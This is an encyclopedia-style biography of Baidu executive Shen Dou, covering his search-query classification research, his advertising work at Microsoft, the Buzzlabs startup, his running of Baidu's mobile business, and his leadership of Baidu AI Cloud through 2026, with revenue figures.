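# Shen Dou: career from search research to president of Baidu AI Cloud

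## Education, search research and first jobs

Shen Dou (沈抖, "Dou Shen" in his English-language papers) is an executive vice president of the Chinese technology company Baidu and president of its AI Cloud Group. Baidu began as a search company that made its money from advertising, and now also sells cloud computing and AI. Its founder and chief executive, Robin Li, has divided it into business groups, and Shen has led two of them. The Mobile Ecosystem Group runs search, the Baidu App, most online advertising and the feed, a stream of articles and videos that software selects for each user. The AI Cloud Group sells computing, AI models and AI applications, mainly to companies and public bodies. Before leading either group, Shen researched how a search engine can work out what somebody wants from two or three typed words.

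### Degrees

Baidu's company biography of Shen, *Dou Shen*, lists a bachelor's degree in engineering from North China Electric Power University, a master's in engineering from Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate in computer science from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), all without years. Only company biographies support the bachelor's degree, but there is independent evidence for the other two. Shen finished a master's thesis at Tsinghua in 2004 on methods of processing web data. He defended his doctoral thesis, *Learning-based Web Query Understanding* (Shen, 2007), on 8 June 2007. The computer scientist Qiang Yang supervised his doctorate.

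### From web pages to queries

Shen's early work dealt with whole web pages. Web directories of the time sorted pages into topics by hand, and software that tried to do the same made errors because of menus, banners and copyright lines. In *Web-page Classification through Summarization*, a 2004 conference paper, Shen, Chen and colleagues proposed summarizing each page first and classifying the summary. To test the idea, they replaced the pages with descriptions written by human editors, which raised accuracy by 14.8 percent over the full text. They then combined four automatic ways of picking out a page's important sentences, one of which used the page's layout to find its main content. This raised accuracy by about 12.9 percent, most of the gain achieved with the human-written descriptions.

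A search query contains much less text to classify than a web page. In 2005 the organizers of the KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, took 800,000 queries from a month's log of Microsoft's MSN search engine and asked entrants to sort them into 67 topics, with at most five topics per query. Shen was one of seven members of the winning HKUST team. Piatetsky-Shapiro (2005) reported in *KDD Cup 2005 Winners* that the team received all three awards, for precision, performance and creativity, and that no team had done this before.

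*Query Enrichment for Web-query Classification* (Shen, Pan and colleagues, 2006) describes the winning method in full. In the contest, 79 percent of the queries had four words or fewer. Many had several meanings, such as "apple", which is both a fruit and a computer company. Others used words too new for any dictionary, such as "podcast" at the time. The organizers supplied only 111 queries with correct answers, far too few to train a classifier on 67 topics in the usual way.

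### How the method worked

The team used search engines to turn each short query into a much longer text, then classified that text. For example, they would send "apple" to Google, the LookSmart directory and a small search engine of their own. Many of the pages returned already had a topic label because human editors had filed them in a web directory. On Google, "apple" led to pages under Computers/Systems and Business/Food and Related Products.

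Those labels came from the directory, and the contest used different ones, so the team had to map one set to the other. Their first type of classifier matched words. If a directory label shared its key words with a contest topic, a page with that label counted as a vote for the topic, and the topics with the most votes ranked highest. The team added plurals and synonyms to catch more matches, so that "hardware" also covered devices and equipment. The word "food" connects the second apple label to the contest's Living/Food & Cooking. But "systems" doesn't obviously match anything in Computers/Hardware, the other answer that Shen and his co-authors wanted for this query. Word matching was usually right when it produced an answer, but quite often it produced none, because about 80,000 of the 354,000 categories in Google's directory matched no contest topic.

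So the team added a support vector machine, a statistical classifier that learns a boundary between groups of examples. It ignored the labels and used the titles, short extracts and web addresses of the search results. To train it, the team collected about 1.54 million pages from the Open Directory Project, a hand-compiled catalogue of the web, and kept the roughly 500,000 that word matching could place under a contest topic. They drew a random 15,000 pages from any topic that had more, to keep the largest topics from dominating. A page about Apple's computers uses much the same vocabulary as the hardware pages in that collection, whatever its label, and the support vector machine could detect this similarity.

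The last step was a vote among four classifiers, three that matched words (one for each search engine) and the support vector machine. The team submitted two versions. In one, all four votes counted equally. In the other, the weight of classifier *i* on topic *j* was

w(i, j) = p(i, j) / [p(1, j) + p(2, j) + … + p(n, j)]

where p(i, j) is the share of classifier *i*'s answers on topic *j* that were correct in the 111 examples. A classifier that was good on sport and poor on shopping would thus have more say on sport. For "apple", the ideal output was Computers/Hardware followed by Living/Food & Cooking.

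Google's directory search returned pages for about 500,000 of the 800,000 queries, and its ordinary web search covered another 200,000. For the rest, the team tried Google's "Did you mean" suggestions, which corrected "a cantamoeba" to "acanthamoeba", a microbe, and covered about 60,000 queries. Splitting run-together strings such as "wheelbearingproblemsdamage" into words covered 30,000 more. The team gave up on the last 10,000, which included strings such as "dddddfdfdfdfdf".

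### The scores

Nobody could check 800,000 answers by hand, so the organizers picked 800 queries at random and had three people label them. They scored entries on precision, the share of a system's labels that were correct, and on F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of the correct labels that the system found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The paper's abstract has the team's two best scores the wrong way round. The body of the paper gives them as follows.

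| Entry | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| HKUST, equal votes | 0.444 | 0.414 |
| HKUST, weighted votes | 0.426 | 0.424 |
| Runner-up on each measure | 0.405 | 0.341 |

The simpler version did better on F1, probably because 111 examples were too few to estimate a separate set of weights for each of 67 topics. The weighted version improved steadily as Shen and colleagues gave it more examples.

The winning F1 of 0.444 was not far below the average of 0.509 that the three human labelers got when Shen and colleagues scored each one against the others. The task had no single right answer, and the labelers disagreed with one another. One gave the average query 2.4 topics and another gave it 3.8. When the team took the shortcut of looking queries up in a dictionary database instead of searching the web, F1 was only about 0.2.

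The process was slow for anyone outside a search company because fetching results from Google took about a second per query. The classifiers needed only a few thousandths of a second. The authors estimated that the whole process would take around a tenth of a second on a search engine's own servers.

There was another practical weakness, and Shen and three co-authors took it up in *Building Bridges for Web Query Classification* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2006). Whenever a company changed its list of topics, it would have to collect new training pages and train the classifier again. Their alternative was to train once, on the large directory, and use the directory's categories as a bridge between queries and any list of topics:

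P(topic | query) ∝ Σ P(topic | bridge) × P(query | bridge) × P(bridge)

The sum runs over the directory's categories. A topic scores well when its words and the query's words are both likely to appear in the same categories, so "apple" can be matched to Computers/Hardware through Computers/Systems even though "systems" and "hardware" are different words. Adding this classifier to the old ones raised precision by 9.7 percent and F1 by 3.8 percent over the best contest results, though the researchers had the advantage of working on the contest's data after the contest ended. The paper won Shen first prize in a Hong Kong student competition, according to HKUST's *IEEE (HK) Computational Intelligence Chapter PG Student Research Paper Competition* (2007).

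### Microsoft's advertising laboratory

Shen and his co-authors had named advertising as a use for query classification in both 2006 papers, and he went on to work in advertising next. Baidu's biography places him in Microsoft's adCenter group but gives no dates. By 2008 he was at adCenter Labs in Redmond, near Seattle, the address on Shen, Surendran and Li's *Report on the Second KDD Workshop on Data Mining for Advertising* (2008). Microsoft had formed the laboratory in 2006, and Xconomy's *The Future of Online Video Ads, from Microsoft's adCenter Labs* (2008) described a staff of 120 whose main purpose was to compete with Google in advertising matched to web page content.

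The workshop report is a fair guide to the problems Shen faced. In sponsored search, an advertiser bids on keywords and the search engine places the advertisement beside the results. The engine has to choose advertisements that fit the query and also make money, which means estimating how likely a user is to click on each one. In contextual advertising there is no query, so the software has to match the advertisement to the text of a page. Both depend on guessing what the user wants. Shen's former supervisor Yang co-wrote a workshop paper on using a person's earlier searches to detect whether the current one was leading to a purchase.

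Shen kept publishing research at Microsoft. Webis's bibliography lists a February 2008 paper on recognizing personal names in searches, a topic from his thesis, and two papers from November 2009, one on classifying product searches and one on using relationships between terms to classify text better. It is hard to tell how much of this work went into Microsoft's products. In February 2008 Microsoft (2008) demonstrated a tool from adCenter Labs that sorted queries and web pages into categories, so that an advertiser could bid on "digital cameras" as a whole instead of managing each keyword separately. The tool is very close to Shen's research, but Microsoft did not name the people who built it. TechNode later listed his Microsoft jobs as researcher and research project manager.

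### Buzzlabs

In 2009 Shen and Philip Lee, who had also worked at Microsoft, founded Buzzlabs in Bellevue, near Seattle. An older company biography, The Org's *Dou Shen*, calls Shen "founder", but press reports from when the company was sold consistently name both men. Buzzlabs sold social-media monitoring. Its software collected what people wrote about a business on social networks, microblogs, forums and media-sharing sites, and judged whether the comments were favorable. The customers were again businesses that wanted to know what the public was thinking, but the data now came from posts and reviews instead of searches.

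Buzzlabs did not stay independent for long. Daily Research News' *BuzzLabs Sold to Ad Network CityGrid* (2011) reported on 5 May 2011 that CityGrid Media had bought it. CityGrid, owned by the American internet company IAC, ran an advertising network for local businesses and owned the review sites Citysearch, Insider Pages and Urbanspoon. GeekWire reported that Buzzlabs had six employees. The parties did not disclose the price, so it is not known how much Shen made from the sale. A few weeks earlier, the software company Salesforce had paid $326 million for Radian6, a competitor. That deal shows how much interest there was in the field, but it is no guide to the value of a firm as small as Buzzlabs.

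CityGrid wanted the software for its own advertisers. It planned to add the Buzzlabs dashboard to the system that local merchants already used to manage their advertising, so that they could also follow what customers were writing about them there, Nakano reported in *Social Media Monitoring Gets Boost with BuzzLabs Acquisition*. Woodward reported in *Buzzlabs acquired by CityGrid* that the integration would take three to six months. Lee spoke to GeekWire about the deal, and the reports do not mention what Shen would do at CityGrid. Baidu's biography omits the months between the sale and 2012, when he joined Baidu.

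## Search, advertising and mobile products at Baidu, 2012 to 2022

Shen worked in web search, display advertising, the financial services group and mobile products at Baidu before he took over its largest business in 2019. Baidu's biographies list these four posts without dates. Baidu spun off its financial arm, Du Xiaoman, in 2018, so he probably worked there before then. Huxiu's commentary *百度智能云一拆三，沈抖的第三次组织手术* (2026) has him running the Baidu App and the feed from 2017. If that is right, he went through the first three posts in about five years. Search and advertising were close to his earlier research and his work at Microsoft.

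By May 2019, Shen was vice president of mobile products. Baidu (2019) credited him with overseeing the development of the Baidu App, the short-video app Haokan, and the Smart Mini Program, which let other companies run their services inside the Baidu App.

### How the mobile business worked

Baidu had been the main way into the Chinese web on desktop computers, and it still had about 70 percent of the search market in 2019, according to *Robin Li issues call to arms as Baidu slumps to first loss* (Meng and Dai, 2019). But on phones, people could watch films, read the news, shop and order food inside apps from Alibaba or Tencent without opening a search engine. Much of what those apps contained did not appear in Baidu's results. ByteDance was also taking advertising money with its news app Toutiao and its short-video app Douyin.

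Baidu responded by combining search with a feed in its own Baidu App, so that people who came to look something up might stay to read or watch. Robin Li told investors in May 2019 that the combination made users more likely to stick with the app, according to the transcript in AllMind's *BIDU Q1 2019 Earnings Call*. The feed's articles and videos came from Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing network, where media companies and individuals had 2.1 million accounts by March 2019.

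Baidu launched mini-programs in July 2018, which did for services what Baijiahao did for articles. A mini-program is a small application that another company builds and that runs inside the Baidu App without installation. Li gave examples on a results call in early 2020, transcribed in StatementDog's *百度 (BIDU) 2019 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. China's six major express delivery companies all had mini-programs, and a search for "express delivery" showed them on a single card, where a logged-in user could pick a courier and track a parcel. Another mini-program let workers look up their housing fund, a compulsory savings scheme, by scanning their face.

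Shen explained the reasoning in an October 2021 interview with Jiemian News, which Cui published in *Baidu's journey for new meaning*. If a user searches for a film and Baidu sends her to a ticket seller, she will go straight to the seller next time, and Baidu will have lost her. Shen wanted the app to stay useful after the first search, for instance by helping her discuss the film with other viewers, buy merchandise or find something similar. This meant guessing what the user would want next, whereas his doctoral research had dealt with guessing what a single query meant.

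Other companies joined because the app brought them customers. The question-and-answer site Zhihu had more than two million daily users on its mini-program within two weeks of release. Jia.com, a home-decoration business, turned nearly 30 percent more of its sales leads into in-person consultations through its mini-program than through its mobile website. These are Baidu's own examples, and Li presumably chose successful ones.

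Many advertisers were too small to build a mini-program. For them, Baidu had Managed Page, which hosted their landing pages (the pages that open when someone clicks an advertisement). A small merchant could open an account and leave the servers and software to Baidu.

In the first quarter of 2019, online marketing brought in RMB 17.7 billion of Baidu's RMB 24.1 billion revenue, or 73 percent. Some of it came from advertisements on partner websites and apps, and Baidu had to bid against rivals for that traffic. Herman Yu, the chief financial officer, told investors that the company now cared more about growth inside its own apps. That growth took longer to earn back its cost, because Baidu paid for app installations and promotion at the start and recovered the money over the years that a user stayed, whereas partner traffic produced revenue in the same quarter as its cost.

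### The change of May 2019

On 16 May 2019 Baidu reported a net loss of RMB 327 million, about $49 million, for the first quarter of the year. It was the company's first quarterly loss since it listed in 2005. In the same quarter of 2018 it had made a net profit of RMB 6.7 billion.

Revenue had grown by 15 percent, but costs grew much faster, partly because Baidu had run a large promotion around the state broadcaster's New Year gala. Yicai Global's *Baidu Posts First Quarterly Loss Since Listing* quoted Yu as saying that the company gave users RMB 1.9 billion in red packets, the traditional gifts of money. Selling and administrative expenses nearly doubled, to RMB 6.1 billion. Larger losses at iQIYI, Baidu's video-streaming subsidiary, pushed the company into a loss. Without iQIYI, Baidu would have made a profit of RMB 703 million, 90 percent less than a year before.

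Advertising revenue grew by only 3 percent. Li blamed the economy, new government rules for particular industries, a glut of advertising space and a change that Baidu had imposed on its health advertisers.

Hailong Xiang, the senior vice president who ran search, resigned the same day after 14 years at Baidu. Pandaily's *Baidu Posts First Quarterly Loss Since IPO* (2019) said he had managed about 90 percent of the company's revenue, which looks high given that advertising made up 73 percent. Baidu promoted Shen to senior vice president in his place and renamed the search business the mobile business. By February 2020 Baidu was calling it the Mobile Ecosystem Group (MEG).

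Neither Baidu's announcement nor Li's remarks to investors gave a reason for Xiang's departure, but Caixin's *Baidu's Management Reshuffle Taps Young Blood After First Quarterly Loss* (2019) reported that Baidu had cited "personal reasons". Li talked about a program to develop younger managers, which also gave established leaders the option to retire. Shen was about 40 at the time. In a memo to staff that week, Li told senior managers that saying "I have tried" was no longer enough.

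Li evidently expected people to search mainly inside the app, so he gave the whole business to Shen, who had been building the app. This explains the choice better than the idea that Li simply replaced a failing executive with a successful one, since the New Year promotion was largely meant to bring people to Baidu's apps, and Shen was responsible for the main one.

Several senior people from the old search business left around the same time. Song (2020), in *Two ex-Baidu executives join ByteDance's search engine effort*, relayed a report from unnamed sources that Shen had also replaced Wu Haifeng, the vice president for search, who later joined ByteDance. In June 2019, Dou Shicong (2019), in *Fourth Baidu VP This Year Is Said to Depart Chinese Tech Titan*, relayed a newspaper report that the search business's chief technology officer was leaving too. Shen therefore had to run Baidu's main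 source of revenue while some of the people who knew it best were leaving.

### Senior or executive vice president

Baidu's current biography lists Shen as executive vice president "since May 2019", but the announcement that month named him senior vice president. He joined iQIYI's board in September 2019, and his director biography there also described him as senior vice president of Baidu, in charge of MEG. Baidu's head of investor relations introduced him with the same title on a results call that Reportify's *BIDU(BIDU)* (2020) dates to 27 February 2020.

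Baidu (2020) filed its annual report for 2019 about two weeks later, on 13 March, and listed Shen under the higher title of executive vice president, which he had supposedly held since the previous May. The report also changed the title given for his earlier job from vice president of mobile products to senior vice president. *Directors and Senior Management*, part of Baidu's documents for a Hong Kong listing in 2021, used the same wording and gave May 2019 as his date of appointment. GuruFocus' *Q1 2020 Baidu Inc Earnings Call Transcript* (2020) lists him as executive vice president on the May 2020 results call, and he still had that title on the call for the last quarter of 2021.

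| Date | Document | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2019 | Promotion announcement | Senior vice president |
| From September 2019 | iQIYI director biography | Senior vice president |
| 27 February 2020 | Results call | Senior vice president |
| 13 March 2020 | Annual report for 2019 | Executive vice president "since May 2019" |
| May 2020 | Results call | Executive vice president |
| 2021 | Hong Kong listing document | Executive vice president, appointed May 2019 |

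Most likely, Baidu promoted Shen twice, to senior vice president in May 2019 and to executive vice president in early 2020, and whoever updated his biography attached the new title to the old date. He took over the mobile business in May 2019, but almost certainly became executive vice president later.

Shen also sat on the board of Trip.com, an online travel agency, by March 2020. Li was a director there as well.

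### Results under Shen

Baidu published different measures at different times, so the same figures are not available for both the start and end of Shen's tenure. The nearest available comparisons come from Baidu's reports, except the later figure for daily users, which Shen gave to Cui.

| Measure | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu App daily users | 174 million (March 2019) | Over 220 million (October 2021) |
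| Mini-program monthly users | 181 million (March 2019) | 416 million (March 2021) |
| Baijiahao accounts | 2.1 million (March 2019) | 4.2 million (March 2021) |
| Managed Page's share of core online marketing revenue | About a quarter (late 2019) | Over 40 percent (late 2021) |

In its annual report for 2020, Baidu defined a "user" as a mobile device that opened the app, so one person with two phones would count as two users.

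Mini-programs and Baijiahao grew quickly, but growth in the app's daily users slowed. They rose by 28 percent in the year before Shen's promotion, and by roughly the same percentage over the next two and a half years. Part of the later rise came in the first weeks of the pandemic, when people stayed at home and Li reported record use.

Monthly users continued to grow faster than daily users. Baidu (2021) reported 558 million monthly users for March 2021, and the company reported 622 million for December 2021, up 14 percent in a year. When Cui suggested that daily use had stopped growing, Shen replied that it was still going up. He also said that he could make the monthly numbers look good by buying advertisements, but if daily use fell behind, "that's not high-quality growth." His own figures only partly met that standard. He thought the app could still gain users among old people, young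 people and people in the countryside, and mentioned a large-print version that had reached 500,000 monthly users within a few months.

Baidu's total revenue fell by 7 percent in the first quarter of 2020, to RMB 22.5 billion, as the pandemic hit advertisers in travel, property, cars and health care. Baidu said at the time that searches inside its app, which its strategy depended on, were growing faster and were more profitable than searches in browsers. By the summer of 2020, in-app revenue was growing again. Online marketing revenue rose by 12 percent in 2021, compared with an industry average of 9.2 percent, according to *百度MEG销售体系全面调整* (Lin, 2022). Some of that growth was recovery from a weak 2020, but Baidu's competitors were recovering too.

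Shen had less success in moving the business away from advertising. "We still make most of our money from ads," he told Cui, and he called what Baidu earned from its users "far from enough". He wanted people to pay for medical consultations, live streams and selected content. He also said Baidu had not been the earliest in mobile and had spent some time debating whether its app should only provide information or also connect people with services. In short video, he said, Baidu was looking for a niche for Haokan and did not want it to become "the next Douyin".

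In these years, Shen got other companies and publishers to put much more of their material inside Baidu's app and returned its advertising to growth, but he did not find a second source of income of comparable size. Huxiu's commentary mentions that some people, whom it does not name, credited him with "rebuilding Baidu" in this period, but the figures support a more modest claim.

### Complaints about advertisements and search results

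Baidu's search business had its worst scandal in 2016, before Shen ran it. Wei Zexi, a student with cancer, followed a prominent Baidu result to an expensive and controversial experimental treatment, and later died. Xiang was head of search at the time. Baidu then tightened its control of medical advertising, which had been one of its main sources of revenue.

Early in 2019 Baidu went further and required health advertisers to move their landing pages onto its own platform. Most had done so by the end of March. Yu warned that this would reduce revenue in the short term but said it would improve the service. The likely benefit is that Baidu can inspect pages more easily on its own system than on advertisers' websites. Yu also planned to extend the policy to other trades, such as removal firms and home repairs. Hosted pages appear to have spread widely under Shen, since Managed Page's share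 of revenue grew. In June 2019, soon after he took over, Baidu started a medical encyclopedia with material from hospital directors and other specialists. Li reported that daily users of health search in the app had risen by 35 percent in the year to December 2019. This increase is little evidence that the medical information or the advertisements had become more reliable.

Another complaint was that Baidu's search results favored pages the company hosted itself. A former journalist made this accusation early in 2019 in a widely shared essay, "Baidu as a Search Engine Is Dead". The argument centered on Baijiahao, and Shen was already responsible for the app that distributed its articles. The criticism is serious because a search engine that also hosts content has a financial reason to rank that content above better pages elsewhere.

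Cui raised a similar complaint with Shen in 2021, asking whether keeping people inside Baidu contradicted the purpose of a search engine, which was to help them find something and move on. Shen answered that he wanted "a new way of searching", in which Baidu would stay with the user through each step. Later in the interview he criticized technology companies that kept users on their own platforms, saying that this held back innovation and sometimes spread misinformation. Yet he had just said that Baidu's app encouraged people to do as much as possible within the Baidu ecosystem. He defended Baidu's openness by pointing out that other companies could use its mini-program technology in their own apps and websites. This is a reasonable answer for developers, but it does not address the essay's complaint about how Baidu ranked its results.

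### The last reorganization

In April 2021 MEG adopted a strategy called "X+Y", in which X meant reaching more users across its apps and Y meant going deeper into particular fields such as health, cars, live streaming and trade between businesses. In March 2022 Shen reorganized the sales force to match. He replaced its four divisions, which were organized by how Baidu sold its advertising, for instance directly to large customers or through agents, with nine departments. Four of these each served a group of industries: consumer goods, health, content and business services.

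Shen told Lin that the new structure would help Baidu understand what each industry needed and, in time, sell it digital services beyond marketing. As an example of where this could lead, Lin cited Anhui Heli, a forklift maker that advertised through Baidu and was now discussing AI for moving goods. Shen said the change involved no job cuts, though he acknowledged that Baidu had closed some businesses the year before.

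Shen left MEG before it was clear how the new sales force would perform. Pandaily's *Baidu Adjusts Management, Accelerating Development of AI Cloud Group* (2022) reports that Li moved him to the AI Cloud Group on 5 May 2022 and that Jackson He took over MEG.

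## Running Baidu AI Cloud since May 2022

In the executive rotation of 5 May 2022, Shen took over the AI Cloud Group (ACG) from Wang Haifeng, who remained Baidu's chief technology officer. Pandaily reported that Robin Li wanted Shen to combine cloud and AI faster and achieve a "quantitative to qualitative change in scale and health", which presumably meant making the business larger and profitable.

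Pandaily called Shen "head" of the group, and TechNode wrote only that he would take charge of it. By October 2026, *Southern Metropolis Daily* was calling him president in *百度智能云事业群调整，百度副总裁阮瑜出任小度科技负责人* (2026). There is no sign of a promotion in between, so "president" is probably the formal title of the job he took in 2022.

Shen's slogan for the job was 云智一体, roughly "cloud and intelligence as one". An ordinary cloud company rents out servers and storage, which customers can get from several suppliers at similar prices. A customer that also uses its supplier's AI models buys more and has more reason to stay. Li Zhe wrote in a 2026 Huxiu column that Shen rearranged the group's business lines around the slogan.

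### What the group sells

Li Xinma (2026) reported in *百度做AI，是“赶晚集”还是长期主义？* that Robin Li describes AI as a business with four layers: chips at the bottom, then cloud infrastructure, models and applications. ACG's customers can buy from any layer, but other parts of Baidu supply the chips and the ERNIE models.

At the lower end, the group rents out computing power through its GPU Cloud, where customers subscribe to AI chips to train or run models. Some of the chips are Baidu's own Kunlun series. Caixin Global's *Baidu Targets Enterprise Cloud Market with a Raft of Industry-Specific AI Agents* (2025) mentioned a cluster of 30,000 of them in April 2025. In November 2026 Baidu presented Tianchi, a system that links 1,024 chips closely enough to work as one computer. It should go on sale in 2027.

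The next product up is Qianfan, a platform that lets companies use ERNIE or another developer's model without owning AI hardware. Companies can adapt the model to their needs, and they pay by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. The industry calls this model-as-a-service (MaaS). The top layer consists of applications and agents, which use other software to carry out a task in several steps. DuMate does office work, and Famou looks for better solutions to technical problems such as factory scheduling.

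The carmaker Changan bought an assistant for its Deepal cars that entertains and teaches children during journeys, according to Caixin Global. The exact arrangement isn't known, but roughly speaking, a carmaker's developers usually try several models on Qianfan, choose one and adapt it with examples of the conversations they want. Engineers connect it to the car's screen and media library. When a child asks for a story about dinosaurs, the car sends the request to Qianfan, the model writes an answer on chips in a data center, and the carmaker pays for the tokens. To train its own model instead, Changan would rent chips through GPU Cloud and pay the subscription even when they were idle.

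Rent comes in steadily once Baidu has paid for the chips, while token income rises and falls with use. The engineers' work is the hardest to make money from, because they may have to do much of it again for the next customer.

At the laser company Haigao, four robot arms cut the same workpiece, and staff had to decide which section each arm would cut and when it would start, without letting the arms collide. The agent Famou used production data to predict how long each step would take, rearranged the work and then checked the arms' paths for conflicts. This account comes from *AI业务收入占比又过半，百度押注智能组织的深层逻辑* (2026), a promotional feature on Caixin's website, so it is best read as Baidu's own.

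### Selling ERNIE to companies, 2023 to 2025

Baidu released its chatbot ERNIE Bot on 16 March 2023. Li Xinma calls it the first Chinese product to compete with ChatGPT, a few months ahead of most competitors. That year Baidu also opened ERNIE to other companies through Qianfan, which gave Shen an early start in selling access to large models.

Baidu started early but did not keep its lead. Li Zhe cites figures from the research firm IDC that put Qianfan first in China's MaaS market in the first half of 2024, with a 32.4 percent share. He gives Baidu a more recent share of only about 10 percent for the use of models over public clouds, against 49.5 percent for ByteDance's Volcano Engine and 28 percent for Alibaba Cloud. These figures measure different things, so Baidu's share did not necessarily fall by two-thirds, but ByteDance's cloud was clearly handling far more model traffic. Baidu was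 stronger in installing models on customers' own systems, especially at state-owned companies, and Li Zhe says it won more large-model tenders than any other company two years in a row.

Shen reorganized the group when he arrived in 2022 and again in September 2024. Li Zhe describes the second reorganization as a retreat, in which Shen decided what the cloud business would not do. Ruan Yu, the only vice president Shen had brought with him in 2022, carried out the merger of the group's application and product departments in 2024.

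In June 2025 the group introduced agents for transport, cars, medicine and environmental services. The following month Ruan said that a transport agent had cut the time to deal with dangerous incidents from an hour to 30 minutes, and predicted that customers would increasingly pay for results. Caixin Global put AI cloud revenue at RMB 6.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025, up 42 percent from a year earlier, with an operating margin above 10 percent.

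### The reorganizations of 2026

In August 2026 Shen divided the group's product and development teams into three divisions. TechNode's *Baidu Cloud reportedly separates its AI agent and MaaS businesses* (2026) relayed the news from the Chinese outlet LatePost. The old platform division became the agents division, while Qianfan and the rest of the MaaS business moved to infrastructure. All three heads reported directly to Shen.

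| Division | Head | Business | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Hou Zhenyu | GPU Cloud, Qianfan | Cost and efficiency |
| Agents | Yin Dawei | DuMate and other agents | Tasks completed from start to finish, then users and payments |
| Applications | Ruan Yu | Industry software, data | Number of industry customers, reuse of existing software |

Hou had spent his career on Baidu's infrastructure and was best known for keeping its systems running during the 2019 New Year gala, the promotion that contributed to Baidu's first quarterly loss. Yin came from search, had no cloud computing experience, and had moved over from MEG only in October 2025. Li Zhe thinks Shen chose Yin because DuMate needed someone who knew how to attract and keep individual users.

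In Li Zhe's summary, computing was there to make money, agents to give investors a story, and applications to deal with the costs of the past. He also saw the move of Qianfan as a demotion and an admission that Baidu would not compete for first place in token volume. The move also made financial sense if profit from selling tokens depends on how cheaply a company can run its chips, since one manager could then be responsible for both. SiliconFlow, which rents computing power and resells it as tokens, had a gross margin of minus 119 percent on its public cloud business in 2025, whereas Tencent, which owns its computing, said its MaaS margin was about the same as its overall cloud margin.

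The target for reusing software was meant to reduce the group's dependence on custom projects. Chinese customers usually award contracts at a fixed price to the lowest bidder, so Baidu can't charge extra for the weeks its engineers spend on site working out what the customer needs. It recovers that cost only if the next customer can use the same software.

Ruan had little time to meet the target. *Southern Metropolis Daily* reported on October 28 that Shen's group had dissolved the applications division. Its teams moved to infrastructure, agents and a service center. The center was renamed the industry applications and technical services center and kept its head. Ruan moved to Xiaodu, Baidu's consumer-device business. Both she and the head of the center still report to Shen.

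Baidu described the result as two layers, infrastructure and agents, and said the change would help the teams work together. The renamed center still does custom work for industries, but that work is no longer one of the group's main divisions. The applications division existed for about two months, too short to show whether it could have worked.

### What Shen does not control

Shen sells ERNIE but does not develop it. According to Li Zhe, Robin Li took direct control of model research in November 2025, and two new research departments report to him. In August 2026 Baidu said it wanted to bring ERNIE back into the first tier of foundation models, which Li Zhe reasonably took as an admission that it had fallen out. Shen can't fix a weak ERNIE himself, but he need not lose every customer over it, because Qianfan also offers other developers' models.

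Shen doesn't control all of Baidu's office agents. Kuku, DuMate's rival inside the company, belongs to the Personal Super Intelligence Business Group. Baidu's *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) says the group combines Wenku, a document library, and Drive, an online storage service. The group's president, Wang Ying, reports to Robin Li. As of September 2026, DuMate and Kuku had separate accounts and memberships.

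Li Zhe considers this a weakness, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had all just merged competing agent products. Li Xinma, who uses both of Baidu's agents, disagrees. He says people come to Kuku with files they already keep in Drive and to DuMate with a task they want done, and he expects a forced merger to do more harm than good. He may be right about how people use them, but a company that wants an agent for its staff still has to choose between two Baidu products. Shen can't settle this alone because he has no authority over Wang's group.

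It is less clear who oversees Kunlunxin, the Baidu company that designs the Kunlun chips. There is no good evidence that it reports to Shen, even though some of its revenue appears in the cloud infrastructure results. Li Zhe says Hou's division manages how customers' work is distributed across Kunlun chips, which is a different job from running the company that designs them. Baidu proposed in January 2026 to spin Kunlunxin off and list it separately.

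### Revenue

Baidu publishes no revenue figure that matches Shen's responsibilities exactly. The closest is for AI Cloud Infra, which Baidu (2025) defined as AI infrastructure and platform services for companies and the public sector. AI Cloud Infra had revenue of RMB 4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when Baidu told investors that its whole AI cloud business had revenue of RMB 6.2 billion. Baidu counts DuMate separately, under AI Applications, which also includes Wenku and Drive from Wang's group.

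The figures below come from Baidu's quarterly reports, including its *Announcement of the 2026 First Quarter Results* (2026) and its second-quarter results (2026). Baidu published its third-quarter results on 16 November 2026, and 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026) gives the figures from Baidu's Hong Kong filing.

| Quarter | AI Cloud Infra revenue | Growth on the year | GPU Cloud growth on the year |
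|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | RMB 4.2 billion | 33% | 128% |
| Q4 2025 | RMB 5.8 billion | not given | 143% |
| Q1 2026 | RMB 8.8 billion | 79% | 184% |
| Q2 2026 | RMB 7.3 billion | 50% | 283% |
| Q3 2026 | RMB 8.2 billion | 94% | 191% |

Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 94 percent higher than a year earlier, but the comparison makes growth look stronger than it was. The third quarter of 2025 was the weakest of that year, down from RMB 4.9 billion in each of the two previous quarters. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was also still below its level at the start of the year.

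Li Zhe noticed that Baidu had not explained the drop in the second quarter. GPU Cloud was growing faster than ever, so the drop probably came from something less regular, such as large projects or chip sales. The next quarter's results fit this explanation. GPU Cloud revenue rose by 43 percent from the quarter before, while AI Cloud Infra as a whole rose by 11 percent, according to 凤凰网's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026). The rest of AI Cloud Infra must have grown more slowly or shrunk.

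If GPU Cloud keeps growing, revenue should become steadier. Baidu told investors in November that its three largest GPU Cloud customers had all renewed for several years, one for six times as long as before. Shen said on the same call that some companies had moved AI from trials into their main operations and now needed computing power constantly. Baidu picked these examples, but long contracts are better evidence of demand than a single quarter's growth.

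Qianfan is growing faster from a much lower base. Its token revenue from outside customers rose by 1,159 percent in the year to the third quarter. But Shen had told investors in August that MaaS was still a small part of AI Cloud Infra, and that he expected it to produce profits in the long run as use grew and the cost of running models fell. In November the group launched Ciyuansuo (词元所), a marketplace where other suppliers sell access to models. Baidu tests whether suppliers are running the models they advertise, and gives them credit ratings. More than 100 suppliers applied on the first day, according to Yang Liang (2026) in *百度Q3财报*.

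Cloud computing has not yet replaced the profits of the business Shen used to run. In the third quarter of 2026, AI Cloud Infra brought in about RMB 4 billion more than a year earlier, and online marketing RMB 3.4 billion less, according to 凤凰网财经's *百度三季度收入持平利润大降* (2026). Excluding iQIYI, Baidu's revenue therefore hardly changed, but its adjusted operating profit fell 56 percent in a single quarter, to RMB 1.7 billion. One reason was higher selling and administrative spending. Another was the cost of the cloud business, because Baidu has to buy chips and electricity for each new block of computing power it rents out, while showing one more advertisement costs it much less.

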